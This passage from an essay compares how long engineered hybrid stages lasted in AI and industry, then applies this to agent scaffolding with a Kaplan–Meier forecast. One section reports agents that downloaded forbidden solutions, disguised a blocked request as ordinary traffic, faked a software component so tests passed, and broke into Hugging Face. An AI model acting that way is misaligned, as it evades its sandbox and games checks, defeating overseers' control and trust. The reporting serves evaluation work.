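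With the least training data, the neural system produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the source. It turned a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into a phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination. With 6 million words, the translation kept most of the meaning but called the strategy Syrian. With 12 million or more, it was correct.

Extending the trend from smaller training sets predicts the crossing with the plain phrase-based system more accurately than the crossing with the stronger system. Between 6 and 12 million words, the plain system's lead shrank from 4.0 points to 1.1, which puts the crossing at about 16 million words. That is nearly right. The stronger system's lead fell from 5.5 points at 12 million words to 2.9 at 24 million, which puts the crossing at about 52 million. The actual crossing came at two to four times that amount because the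 neural system's gains slowed down.

Koehn and Knowles also trained German–English systems on five kinds of text, and the results give some support to premise 3 if we measure difficulty by sentence length.

| Text | Words, millions | Words per sentence | Phrase-based, BLEU | Neural, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film subtitles | 114.4 | 8.2 | 22.1 | 25.9 |
| Software | 3.0 | 9.0 | 39.8 | 42.1 |
| Medical | 14.3 | 12.9 | 43.5 | 39.4 |
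| Koran | 9.8 | 20.5 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Law | 18.1 | 25.3 | 34.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system won on the two collections with the shortest sentences and lost on the other three. One of its wins was on software text, even though it had the least data there. Five collections are too few to establish that sentence length made the difference, and they differ in other ways too. But the large English–Spanish systems showed a similar pattern. The neural one was better on sentences of up to about 60 word pieces and worse on longer ones. Beyond 80 pieces, its translations were about 14 percent too short.

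Premise 2's restriction to familiar inputs matters a lot. When Koehn and Knowles took the systems trained on medical text and tested them on legal text, the neural one scored 3.9 and the phrase-based one 10.2. The phrase-based systems tended to leave unfamiliar words in German, so the reader could at least tell something was wrong. The neural systems often wrote a fluent sentence with an unrelated meaning. For example, the one trained on the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls."

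### Better training moved the threshold

Two years later, in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) argued that the neural systems had lost on small datasets because their settings suited large ones. They trained German–English systems on transcribed talks, using 100,000 to 3.2 million English words.

| System | BLEU, 100,000 words | BLEU, 3.2 million words |
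|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, settings close to those of 2017 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| Neural, settings for small datasets | 16.6 | 32.8 |

Much of the improvement at 100,000 words came from using a smaller vocabulary of word pieces and from hiding more words and network units at random during training. With the old settings, the neural system still lost at 3.2 million words. With the new ones, it won narrowly at 100,000 and at every larger size. The new settings therefore lowered the threshold by a factor of at least 32 on the same data. In the waiting-time formula, a factor of 32 equals five years of annual doubling.

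The phrase-based system in this test had no extra text for its language model, so the result doesn't overturn the 2017 finding about the stronger competitor. Sennrich and Zhang defend the choice by noting that neural systems can use extra text too. They also got similar results when translating Korean to English, where the new settings raised the neural score from 2.9 to 10.4, compared with 6.6 for the phrase-based system.

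Östling and Tiedemann (2017), in *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages*, addressed the same problem by building more structure into the neural translator itself, including word alignments that helped it learn how to reorder a sentence. So structure can make up for missing data (premise 1), but it doesn't have to be a separate engineered stage.

The threshold argument is therefore only partly right. Thresholds can be measured for a given method and competitor, but a forecaster who assumes a fixed threshold will miss changes in method equivalent to several years of growth.

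### Causes other than scale

Scarce training data is a good explanation for why the hybrid stage lasted longer in speech translation, but it can't explain why Go and chess programs still use search, since they can generate their own games to train on.

Some hybrid stages lasted longer because researchers had the data but lacked a method. Object detectors learned from hand-drawn boxes for years before DETR added a matching step that trained them to avoid duplicates. Similarly, attention helped translation systems handle long sentences. A missing method doesn't explain the delay in speech recognition, where researchers had CTC from 2006 and attention models from about 2014, but hybrids led on public data until about 2020.

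A new method also doesn't have to copy the part it replaces. Koehn and Knowles compared attention with a conventional program that matches words between languages. The two agreed on 72 to 78 percent of words in five translation directions, but on only 15 percent from German to English, where the translations were still good. Someone who waits for a network to reproduce an engineered part exactly before replacing it might therefore wait too long.

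Product demands such as live transcription kept hybrid speech recognisers in use after end-to-end models had beaten them on benchmarks. But the need for speed can also be a reason to replace a hybrid. In fast object detectors, the time spent deleting duplicate detections was a good reason to remove that step.

Search at run time best explains the long stages in Go and chess, where a program that looks further ahead usually plays better. Translation systems search too, and phrase-based ones usually improve when they keep more partial translations. Koehn and Knowles found that neural translators got worse when they kept more than a certain number, which ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. The wider search found translations that the network rated highly but were too short. More search only helps if the system can judge what it finds, which is easier in chess because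 the rules eventually determine who won.

Heavy investment in the old system may also have prolonged some hybrid stages. Companies had spent years giving hybrid speech recognisers features that end-to-end models lacked, and most commercial recognisers changed slowly. Yet translation companies had also spent years on their systems, and Koehn and Knowles list Google, Systran and the World Intellectual Property Organization among the early adopters of neural translation. Investment seems to delay replacement most when the old system still does something users would miss.

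### What chip-making machines add

Management researchers have studied similar contests between old and new technologies, with better data on what customers bought. Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. A modern printing machine costs more than $20 million, and each new generation prints finer lines.

*Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) examines all ten cases between 1972 and 2009 in which a new generation of semiconductor lithography equipment challenged the dominant one. At launch, every challenger printed finer lines than the dominant generation, but only four took over quickly. The paper distinguishes a machine's performance as developed from its performance as used, because a machine is of little use without masks and coatings that work with it.

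For each case, they counted articles in the main trade journal about the new generation's problems with masks and coatings to find out how many such problems it had. They also compared the old generation's best machine at the challenger's launch with the best one sold later to find out how far the old generation could still improve. Interviews with 32 industry experts helped them interpret the results.

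| Problems with new masks and coatings | Further improvement in the old machines | Cases | Time until the new generation outsold the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| few | little | 4 | 3 years on average |
| few | large | 1 | 7 years |
| many | large | 3 | more than 11 years on average; one had not succeeded by the end of the study |
| many | little | 2 | never, because a later generation overtook both |

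The two factors combined in one of the slow cases. A generation of machines that used 248-nanometre light went on sale in 1988, but the existing coatings didn't work at that wavelength. While chemists developed new coatings, engineers found a better kind of mask for the older machines and reduced their finest lines from 500 to 350 nanometres. The new machines needed 11 years to take the lead.

Old machines improved for three reasons. Some manufacturers chose to prolong the life of designs they had invested in, as Canon did when it kept improving its existing generation after Nikon launched the next. Research on a new generation sometimes produced lenses or coatings that also improved the old one. And when a new generation was badly delayed, the whole industry moved money back to the old one to keep chips improving.

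The second of these has close parallels in AI, where newer technology sometimes strengthened the system it might have replaced. Stockfish improved by learning from positions that Leela had evaluated, and speech-translation cascades improved when teams added large language models. Text translation was more like the cases where replacement came quickly, because phrase-based systems had nearly stopped improving and Google already had the hardware for neural ones.

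The years in the table don't carry over to software, because replacing a factory's machines takes longer and because the study measured sales, which are closer to the deployment crossover than to the benchmark crossover. Two of the study's four groups have only one or two cases. The study is also hard to use for forecasting, because Adner and Kapoor measured how much the old machines improved, which nobody knows in advance.

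### Carburettors with electronics

Carburettors, which mix fuel and air for an engine, lasted longer partly because manufacturers built hybrids. To meet emission standards, car makers needed catalytic converters, and some converters only worked if the mixture stayed constant. *A Feedback Controlled Carburetion System Using Air Bleeds* describes a carburettor that used feedback to keep its mixture constant. Fuel injection, which sprays the fuel in directly, eventually replaced carburettors in cars.

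Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, studied how carburettor manufacturers dealt with the change. Companies that built hybrids of the two technologies used knowledge from the new one to improve their existing products. Those with better hybrids also made better products in the next generation. Similarly, in stereo depth, GC-Net kept the outline of the old pipeline and replaced its steps with learned ones. Work on a hybrid can still be useful after the hybrid is replaced.

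*Technology Counteroffensive Strategies* covers the same industry from 1979 to 1992. Improving the old product, building hybrids and retreating to niches all helped manufacturers, but only delayed the change. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, by Furr and Snow, describes a burst of improvement in the threatened technology, which can give its makers false hope or drive out the new technology. A sudden improvement in a hybrid, whether in carburettors or speech recognition, therefore doesn't show whether the hybrid will last.

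### A checklist for a hybrid near its end

These questions are more useful than the age of the hybrid.

- Does an end-to-end system already handle a realistic version of the task? If not, the end is probably not close.
- Does its disadvantage shrink each time both systems get more data or computing power? Measure this against the strongest hybrid, and expect the gains to slow down.
- Can developers collect or generate the training data it needs?
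- Can the hybrid absorb the same advances, for instance by adding a better model as a part?
- Does extra computing at run time help the hybrid much more than the single model?
- What would users lose by switching, such as speed, easy customisation or sensible behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

For text translation at the start of 2016, most of the answers suggested that the hybrid stage would end quickly. Neural systems worked and were improving fast, back-translation supplied more data, and phrase-based systems had improved little in three years. The fourth question left the most doubt, because the best hybrids could still use a neural translator as a component.

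Speech translation in 2022 looked similar on the first two questions, with direct models close behind cascades or level with them. But paired recordings were scarce, and a cascade could use a better language model as soon as one appeared. Those two answers should have made a forecaster more cautious, though this is easier to see after the cascades of 2024.

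## Where agent scaffolding stands by the same dates

An agent scaffold has six kinds of parts, which have not all reached the same point, so one set of dates for the whole scaffold would be misleading. Suppose a user asks a coding agent why a calendar program shows meetings on the wrong day. The model only reads and writes text. The harness sends it the request and a list of tools, runs the commands it writes, adds their output to the conversation and calls the model again, perhaps a hundred times, until the model writes that it has fixed the bug.

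| Part | In the calendar example | What training could absorb | What any model would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and control flow | a fixed order: find the bug, write a test, edit | choosing the next step | a loop that runs its commands |
| Context and memory | shortening old output when the conversation gets long | deciding what to keep | somewhere to keep it |
| Tool interfaces | special commands for searching and editing files | working well with a plain command line | access to the files |
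| Retries and checking | running the tests after every edit | noticing its own mistakes | a check it can't alter |
| Several models | one model edits, another reviews | reviewing its own work | parallel copies, if time is short |
| Permissions and sandboxing | blocking access to the user's email | staying within the task | limits that hold even if it doesn't |

Some agent scaffolding does work that a model could learn in training, so it resembles a pipeline stage such as the pronunciation dictionary in a speech recogniser. Any model would still need the rest, which is more like the microphone, and nobody counts a microphone as an engineered stage. By that reasoning, an end-to-end agent is a model with a bare loop, a command line, some storage and enforced limits.

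### From ReAct to agents trained on whole tasks

The basic agent loop dates from 2022, when ReAct had a model alternate between reasoning in writing and taking actions. AutoGPT (2023) let the model set its own subtasks, and SWE-agent (2024) gave it special commands for viewing and editing code. In a later post, SWE-agent's developers explained that scaffolds then had to be complicated because language models were good at little besides chatting.

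Planning by engineers clearly helped GPT-4o on SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports from GitHub. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists the model at 23.2 percent with SWE-agent and 38.8 percent with Agentless, a workflow in which engineers fixed the order of the steps.

From 2025, developers trained agents by reinforcement learning on whole tool-using tasks. OpenAI's deep research, which searches the web and writes a report, was an early example. The model attempts the entire task, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, each attempt pushes the model in the direction

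R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ),

where R is the score for the finished task, aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is the text the model had in front of it, and π is the probability it gave to that action. A web search would block an ordinary error signal, much as deleting boxes does in an object detector. Here the signal doesn't have to pass through the search, because a score for the final result is enough.

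In 2025, SWE-agent's developers tested how simple a coding agent could be. They built mini-SWE-agent, which had about 100 lines of code. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4, it solved 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 tasks. Anthropic had reported 70 percent with its own unpublished scaffold. SWE-bench now runs a leaderboard on which every model uses mini-SWE-agent and a plain command line.

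### Models trained inside their own harness

The harness assembles hₜ, so a model trained this way learns to act on one harness's prompts, tool names and summaries. This makes it harder to tell how much of the performance comes from the model. If the model scores lower in a different harness, the first harness may have been helping, or the model may just have adapted to it.

Models learn some of their dependence on particular scaffolds in training. *DCAS* (2026) compared four open models, all fine-tuned for coding, in four scaffolds. Each got worse in at least one scaffold it hadn't trained on, while the base models varied less across scaffolds. *CoTrace* (2026) developed models and a harness together. One model, trained by imitation, solved 35.0 percent of a set of coding tasks in that harness but 24.7 percent in mini-SWE-agent, where it often stopped without proposing any change to the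 code.

How well a model works in an unfamiliar scaffold also depends on how it was trained. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tested models in a scaffold they hadn't trained in. A model trained to imitate recorded runs produced a valid answer 17.7 percent of the time, while one that had practised in synthetic environments did so 83.9 percent of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, tested a recent model in eight configurations of six scaffold families, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) claims that the model's skills transfer well among them.

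Some of what a harness does may also be hard to copy through training. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports attempts to train a model to reproduce what a harness achieves by calling that model repeatedly. More data, different data and longer training didn't close the gap in the settings tested, possibly because many calls together can compute something that would otherwise require a larger model.

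### Coding harnesses differ more in cost than in score

Comparing harnesses takes repeated runs, because an agent solves a somewhat different set of tasks each time. For *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and then repeated the runs with nothing changed. Of the three, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends the most instructions and tool definitions with every step, about 16,600 tokens (word pieces). OpenCode, an open-source product, sends 7,000, and mini-SWE-agent sends 800.

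On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same harness changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks at the median. Switching to another harness also changed 13 percent, and switching the model changed 26 percent. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models on the larger set of easier tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar comparison on 642 repaired tasks, using mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and a third harness, Pi. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in each study. The SWE-bench Verified figures include only first runs.

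| Test | Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Third harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, easier tasks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5 | 66.6 | Claude Code, 69.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, easier tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 70.1 | Claude Code, 78.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, easier tasks | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7 | 82.9 | Claude Code, 82.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, easier tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 93.4 | Claude Code, 95.1 |
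| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.4 | Pi, 96.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 97.7 | Pi, 96.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | 89.9 | 91.6 | Pi, 84.1 |

The choice of harness mattered most for some of the weaker models, partly because a model that solves 97 percent of the tasks has little to gain from a better harness. The largest gap on SWE-bench Verified seems to come from how the harnesses handled responses that hit the length limit. When this happened to Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code prompted it to continue and OpenCode didn't, and 34 OpenCode attempts ended that way.

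METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found much the same with longer tasks. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared time horizons under two commercial products and METR's own general scaffolds. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50 percent success rate. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 beat a plain ReAct loop in 50.7 percent of resamples of the results, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 beat METR's more elaborate Triframe in only 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, both products are mainly for people who check in while the agent works, and METR's tasks had no such person.

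Costs vary much more than scores. In Liu and Han's tests with one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest and did not solve detectably more tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a 40-fold range in tokens per solved task across three harnesses and two models, with pass rates at most 8 points apart. A company could therefore have good reason to change its harness even if the scores stay the same.

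Different scaffolds may still help with different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that picking the best scaffold for each task could bring either Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4 to 100 percent on CORE-Bench. Some of that is probably luck, since any two runs succeed on slightly different tasks. When Liu and Han checked for this with two models, they found 12 cases in which one scaffold solved a task and another failed it in both runs. The same scaffold succeeded both times in 5 of those cases, and the successful scaffold changed in the other 7.

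### Where elaborate scaffolds lose, and where they still win

The most direct test of a scaffold's parts comes from machine-learning engineering, where an agent gets a dataset and up to 24 hours to build a good predictor. Scaffolds for this work often search over many candidate programs or coordinate a team of agents. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested such parts one at a time, mostly with the open model GLM 5.2, on MLE-bench, a set of past data-science competitions.

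- Giving the model a command line and files, instead of asking it for a complete program in a chat, had the largest effect in the study. In the chat version, the harness ran the program and sent back any error. With direct access, the model could inspect the data and debug its own work.
- Four ways of searching over candidate solutions gave similar results. The largest difference was 2.7 percentile points, and the uncertainty range included zero.
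- One long session, in which the model decided for itself what to try next, won medals more often than any of the four.
- More agents didn't help. On 14 competitions the single session won medals in 55.7 percent of attempts, three independent copies in 52.4 percent, and three copies that could message each other in 33.3 percent.

The single session, which Brilliantov and colleagues call Malena, also did as well as or better than four published scaffolds with every frontier model tested. With GLM 5.2, it won medals in 62.5 percent of attempts on a set of 30 competitions, compared with 47.1 percent for the best rival. The researchers built Malena themselves, so they may have tuned it better than its rivals, although they fixed bugs in those systems. Malena also has a little scaffolding of its own, a harness that prompts the model to continue whenever it stops and supplies tools for managing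 background jobs.

With Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model tested, an elaborate scaffold came out slightly ahead, within the margin of uncertainty. Other evidence also suggests that weaker models need more help. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for the small GPT-5.4-mini, and the best one raised its score from about 0.49 to 0.91. The room for improvement shrank when the target model was stronger. (This scaffold was also the work of a model, so "engineered" no longer has to mean that a person wrote it.)

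*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the main evidence against a steady decline in how much scaffolds matter. GAIA's questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, one with a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and one that wrote a plan before carrying it out. He had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. On the harder questions, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 got 56 percent right with ReAct and 84 percent with the three-role scaffold, the largest gap in the study.

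Three things weaken that result. The ReAct version had different tools, with a web browser in place of web search and no text editor. The two structured scaffolds shared the same tools and helped Opus by similar amounts, so the tools may explain much of the gap. The 28-point figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves it. Starace had also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, which removed some of the planning they would otherwise do themselves. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points on the same questions.

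Starace's result still means we can't assume that better models need less scaffolding on every task. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (October 2026) gives a smaller example. Adding a stop-and-report procedure to the prompt of a Codex-based agent raised average scores in all four of its setups on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The procedure still helped with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model that summer, but on a set of command-line tasks the changes were small and mixed.

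### Memory still makes a large difference

A long task can overflow a model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a model with a small window of 20,480 tokens on 169 coding tasks. The model solved 43 when it was given the full conversation in time order, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool output and stepped in if the work stalled.

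Large context windows reduce this problem for coding. mini-SWE-agent has no context management, and in Liu and Han's tests one model overflowed its window on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks. The other harnesses also failed most of those 11 tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 shows a much larger effect with current models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every step. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries (compaction). The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

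The same choice mattered in September for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, % | Provider Adapter, % |
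|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. On the games it solved with both harnesses, it also used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter. The adapter gave no advice about how to play the games, so the gain is evidence for the value of memory, not of planning by engineers.

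OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so the Standard harness also puts Astra in an unfamiliar setting. The 37-point gap between the best scores therefore includes both the benefit of the memory and the harm from the unfamiliar setting. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare companies, and expects a future general AI to solve the games under those conditions.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, though only the second score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still a very large gain.

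### When a new model passes a scaffolded system

On two hard tests, newer models soon outscored systems that owed their results to scaffolding. In early 2026, a scaffolded system by Johan Land reached 72.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. Nine days later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 percent. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48 percent. GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6 percent (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), but on a corrected set of problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

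These cases fit the idea that a scaffold gives early access to what the next model will do without it. They are weaker evidence that one trained model replaced an engineered system, because a company can move a search from a visible scaffold to its own servers, and from outside the result looks like a better model. Deep Think uses extra computing time on each question, and a score doesn't show how much of that time went on searching through alternatives. With Astra on ARC-AGI-3, even the testers couldn't see the private reasoning that the adapter carried from one move to the next.

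### Builders who delete structure and a critic who keeps some

Lance Martin (2025) describes building and partly dismantling an open-source research agent. He had found in 2023 that models couldn't call tools reliably, so in late 2024 he wrote a fixed workflow without tool calling. One model call divided a report into sections, and several others researched and wrote the sections in parallel.

Within months, models had become good at using tools, but his workflow couldn't benefit. He replaced it with a group of agents that planned their own research. Each agent still wrote its own section, and the sections didn't fit together. The reports improved only when he moved all the writing into one final step. The system then ranked in the top ten on a public test of research agents.

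Martin advises making structure easy to remove and reviewing it whenever models improve. He also reports that Sutton's essay strongly influenced the lead developer of Claude Code. But Martin removed only some of his own structure. He kept several agents for gathering information and a framework that saves the agent's progress, and he removed assumptions about how a model should work, some of which had been right when he made them.

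Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, doubts that training can take over everything a business wants from an agent. Chess has a clear winner, but most organisations struggle to define a good result, and many of their unwritten rules don't appear in any data. He also argues that a small special-purpose system may do nearly as well as a large general one for a fraction of the price.

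The argument about goals seems the stronger of the two. The training formula above requires a score R for the finished task. If nobody can say whether a customer complaint was handled well, developers can't train on the whole task directly, and a hand-written procedure may be the only way to pass on what experienced staff know. The comparisons in coding and data science can't test this because their tasks are scored automatically. Cost sometimes favours simpler scaffolds instead, as in several of Liu and Han's comparisons.

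### Permissions stay outside the model

Agents sometimes find answers they are not supposed to use. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71 percent of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 5 percent of runs when the network was open. With the network blocked, Google's Gemini disguised one forbidden request as ordinary traffic to its own model, but the block stopped that too.

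Some agents that couldn't download a software component made a fake one. Their solutions passed the tests on the machine they had been working on, then failed on a clean copy without the fake. In the same study, attempts that ran tests after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. A model can learn to test its own work, but that doesn't replace a check the agent can't alter.

Training can still reduce how often these barriers have to stop an agent. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is the developer's own test of one kind of behaviour, so passing it isn't enough reason to remove the barriers.

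Such parts add little to benchmark scores. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that extra scaffold complexity brings diminishing gains in task success. It adds that business users need safety features that benchmarks don't measure. A harness can therefore keep growing even if it contributes less to benchmark scores.

### Five dates for six parts

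No classical program could do most of these tasks, so the dating rules change slightly here. For each part of a scaffold, the first hybrid win is the date when a scaffold with that part beat one without it. The benchmark crossover is the date when an agent without the part beat the best agent that had it. A tie doesn't count, so the crossover for tool interfaces remains disputed.

Planning is the part of the scaffold that models have taken over most. METR describes the main agent in both Claude Code and Codex as a simple loop, so the large coding products already leave most of the planning to the model, although their prompts still include instructions to keep to-do lists. The hybrid stage has lasted about two years, counting from 2024, when special tools and fixed workflows were clearly useful, and it has not ended for the scaffold as a whole.

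| Part | First hybrid win | First end-to-end system | Benchmark crossover | Deployment crossover | Last-part removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and control flow | passed, 2024 | passed, 2025 | disputed: passed in data science in 2026, contrary result on GAIA | passed in coding by early 2026 | not reached |
| Context and memory | passed by 2026 | passed for shorter tasks, 2025 | not reached | not reached | not reached |
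| Tool interfaces | passed, 2024 | passed, 2025 | disputed: near-ties in 2026 | not reached | not reached |
| Retries and checking | disputed: seldom tested alone | passed by 2026 | disputed: models debug their own work, but some still need prompting to continue | not reached | not reached |
| Several models | disputed: the gain on GAIA may come from the tools | passed, 2022 | disputed: one agent did better in data science in 2026 | not reached | not reached |
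| Permissions and sandboxing | passed by 2026 | disputed: one perfect score on the developer's own test | not reached | not reached | not reached |

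## How to turn the cases into a forecast for agent scaffolding

The parts of an agent scaffold will probably end at different times, so a forecast needs one part and one test. It takes six steps:

1. Write an event that somebody can check.
2. Fix the date when the stage began.
3. Choose past cases to compare it with, including unfinished ones.
4. Estimate the chance that the stage ends by each year.
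5. Adjust for known differences.
6. Say what would change the estimate.

### An event that somebody can check

Planning is a good part of the scaffold to forecast because the evidence on it conflicts. In data science, a single long session did better than elaborate scaffolds, while Starace found large gains from structured scaffolds on GAIA. A checkable forecast could be that, for twelve months, no published harness will beat a minimal harness by more than three percentage points on GAIA's harder questions when both use the same model. The forecast needs some rules for judging whether it came true.

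- A minimal harness is a bare loop with tools, storage and enforced limits. It has no planner, no reviewer and no fixed order of steps.
- Both harnesses get the same tools, model settings and spending limit, since the tools may explain much of Starace's gap.
- Testers run every question several times, with the strongest model from each of three developers.
- If both harnesses score above 95 percent, the forecast is void, because there is no room left for a difference.
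- The event's date is the first day of the twelve months.

The definition of "minimal" has to list the scaffold's parts because labels such as "specialist" are unreliable. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that scaffolds built for one benchmark can beat a general-purpose one, but they add that many of these "specialist" scaffolds are quite general in design.

METR's comparison of Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds is a good model for the test. METR had found in earlier checks that the commercial products were probably no better, but it repeated the comparison with new tasks and newer versions of both. Repeating the test is useful because a single comparison goes out of date quickly.

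For this forecast, a minimal harness only has to tie with a more elaborate one, because the minimal one is simpler to maintain. The historical crossovers required a win. Ties usually come before wins, so a forecast based on how long the historical hybrid systems lasted will be slightly late.

### Comparing with past cases

The start date stays at 2024. The main alternative is 2022, the year of ReAct.

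The third step uses reference-class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the outcomes of similar ones. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) retells a story by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about a team he worked with on a new school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to need another 18 to 30 months, but they took eight years. After they gave that estimate, someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He said that about 40 percent had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years.

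The expert knew all this when he made his own optimistic estimate but hadn't used it. His answer also included the teams that never finished, and leaving them out would have made the project look safer than it was.

The method works best with many similar cases. British transport planners used 172 completed road projects and found that 80 percent had overrun their budgets by at most 32 percent. A planner who accepted a one-in-five risk of an overrun could add 32 percent to the budget. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* warns that similar cases are harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. For agent scaffolding, we have only the eight AI tasks.

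### The Kaplan–Meier calculation

Three of the eight hybrid stages are still running, and treating them as finished today would bias the answer towards short stages, just as leaving them out would. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each unfinished case for as long as anyone has observed it. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, give the formula:

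S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ / nⱼ), over all ages tⱼ up to t.

S(t) is the estimated share of stages that last longer than t years. For each age tⱼ at which a stage ended, dⱼ is the number of stages that ended at that age and nⱼ is the number still running just before it. An unfinished stage counts in nⱼ only up to its present age.

The table uses the time from the first hybrid win to the earliest crossover date, with image classification again counted as zero.

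| Age in years | What happened | Running just before | Share that continued | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Image classification ended | 8 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 3 | Stereo depth ended | 7 | 6/7 | 0.750 |
| 7 | Speech recognition ended | 6 | 5/6 | 0.625 |
| 8.8 | Chess drops out, unfinished | 5 | no change | 0.625 |
| 9 | Object detection ended | 4 | 3/4 | 0.469 |
| 10 | Text translation ended | 3 | 2/3 | 0.313 |
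| over 10 | Go and speech translation drop out, unfinished | 2 | no change | 0.313 |

After ten years, about 31 percent of stages are still running. The finished cases alone would give zero.

Scaffolding has already lasted two years, so it can't be a case like image classification. To take account of this, divide by the share of stages that lasted longer than two years:

chance of ending by age t = 1 − S(t) / S(2).

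Scaffolding reaches age 7 in 2031, so the chance that it will have been replaced by then is 1 − 0.625/0.875, or 29 percent. The chance is 14 percent by 2027, 46 percent by 2033 and 64 percent by 2034. The method gives no estimate for later years because no case has ended after more than ten years.

### The same calculation with other choices

| Choice | Ended by 2027 | By 2029 | By 2031 | By 2033 | By 2034 |
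|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 14% | 14% | 29% | 46% | 64% |
| Scaffolding starts in 2022 | 0% | 17% | 38% | at least 58% | at least 58% |
| Text translation starts in 2014 | 17% | 17% | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Safest crossover dates | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 66% |
| Go and chess left out | 20% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

Dating the start of the scaffold stage to 2022 raises the chance for 2031 from 29 to 38 percent but lowers it for 2027 from 14 percent to zero. That zero is an artefact of having so few cases. None of the eight stages ended between the ages of four and seven, so the method can't assign any probability to those years.

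The estimates differ most for 2033, ranging from 14 to at least 60 percent, so publishing only one row hides most of the uncertainty.

Leaving out Go and chess is defensible. According to D'Arrigo and colleagues, the method assumes that unfinished cases have the same prospects as other cases that have lasted as long. Chess probably doesn't fit that assumption, because search gives it an advantage that object detection never had. The bottom row is the better choice for anyone who thinks planning in agents is more like translation than like chess search.

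### Does faster progress shorten the wait?

The method also assumes that early and late cases have the same chances, and many people would object that AI now moves faster. If every year since 2024 counts as k years of the old kind, the formula becomes

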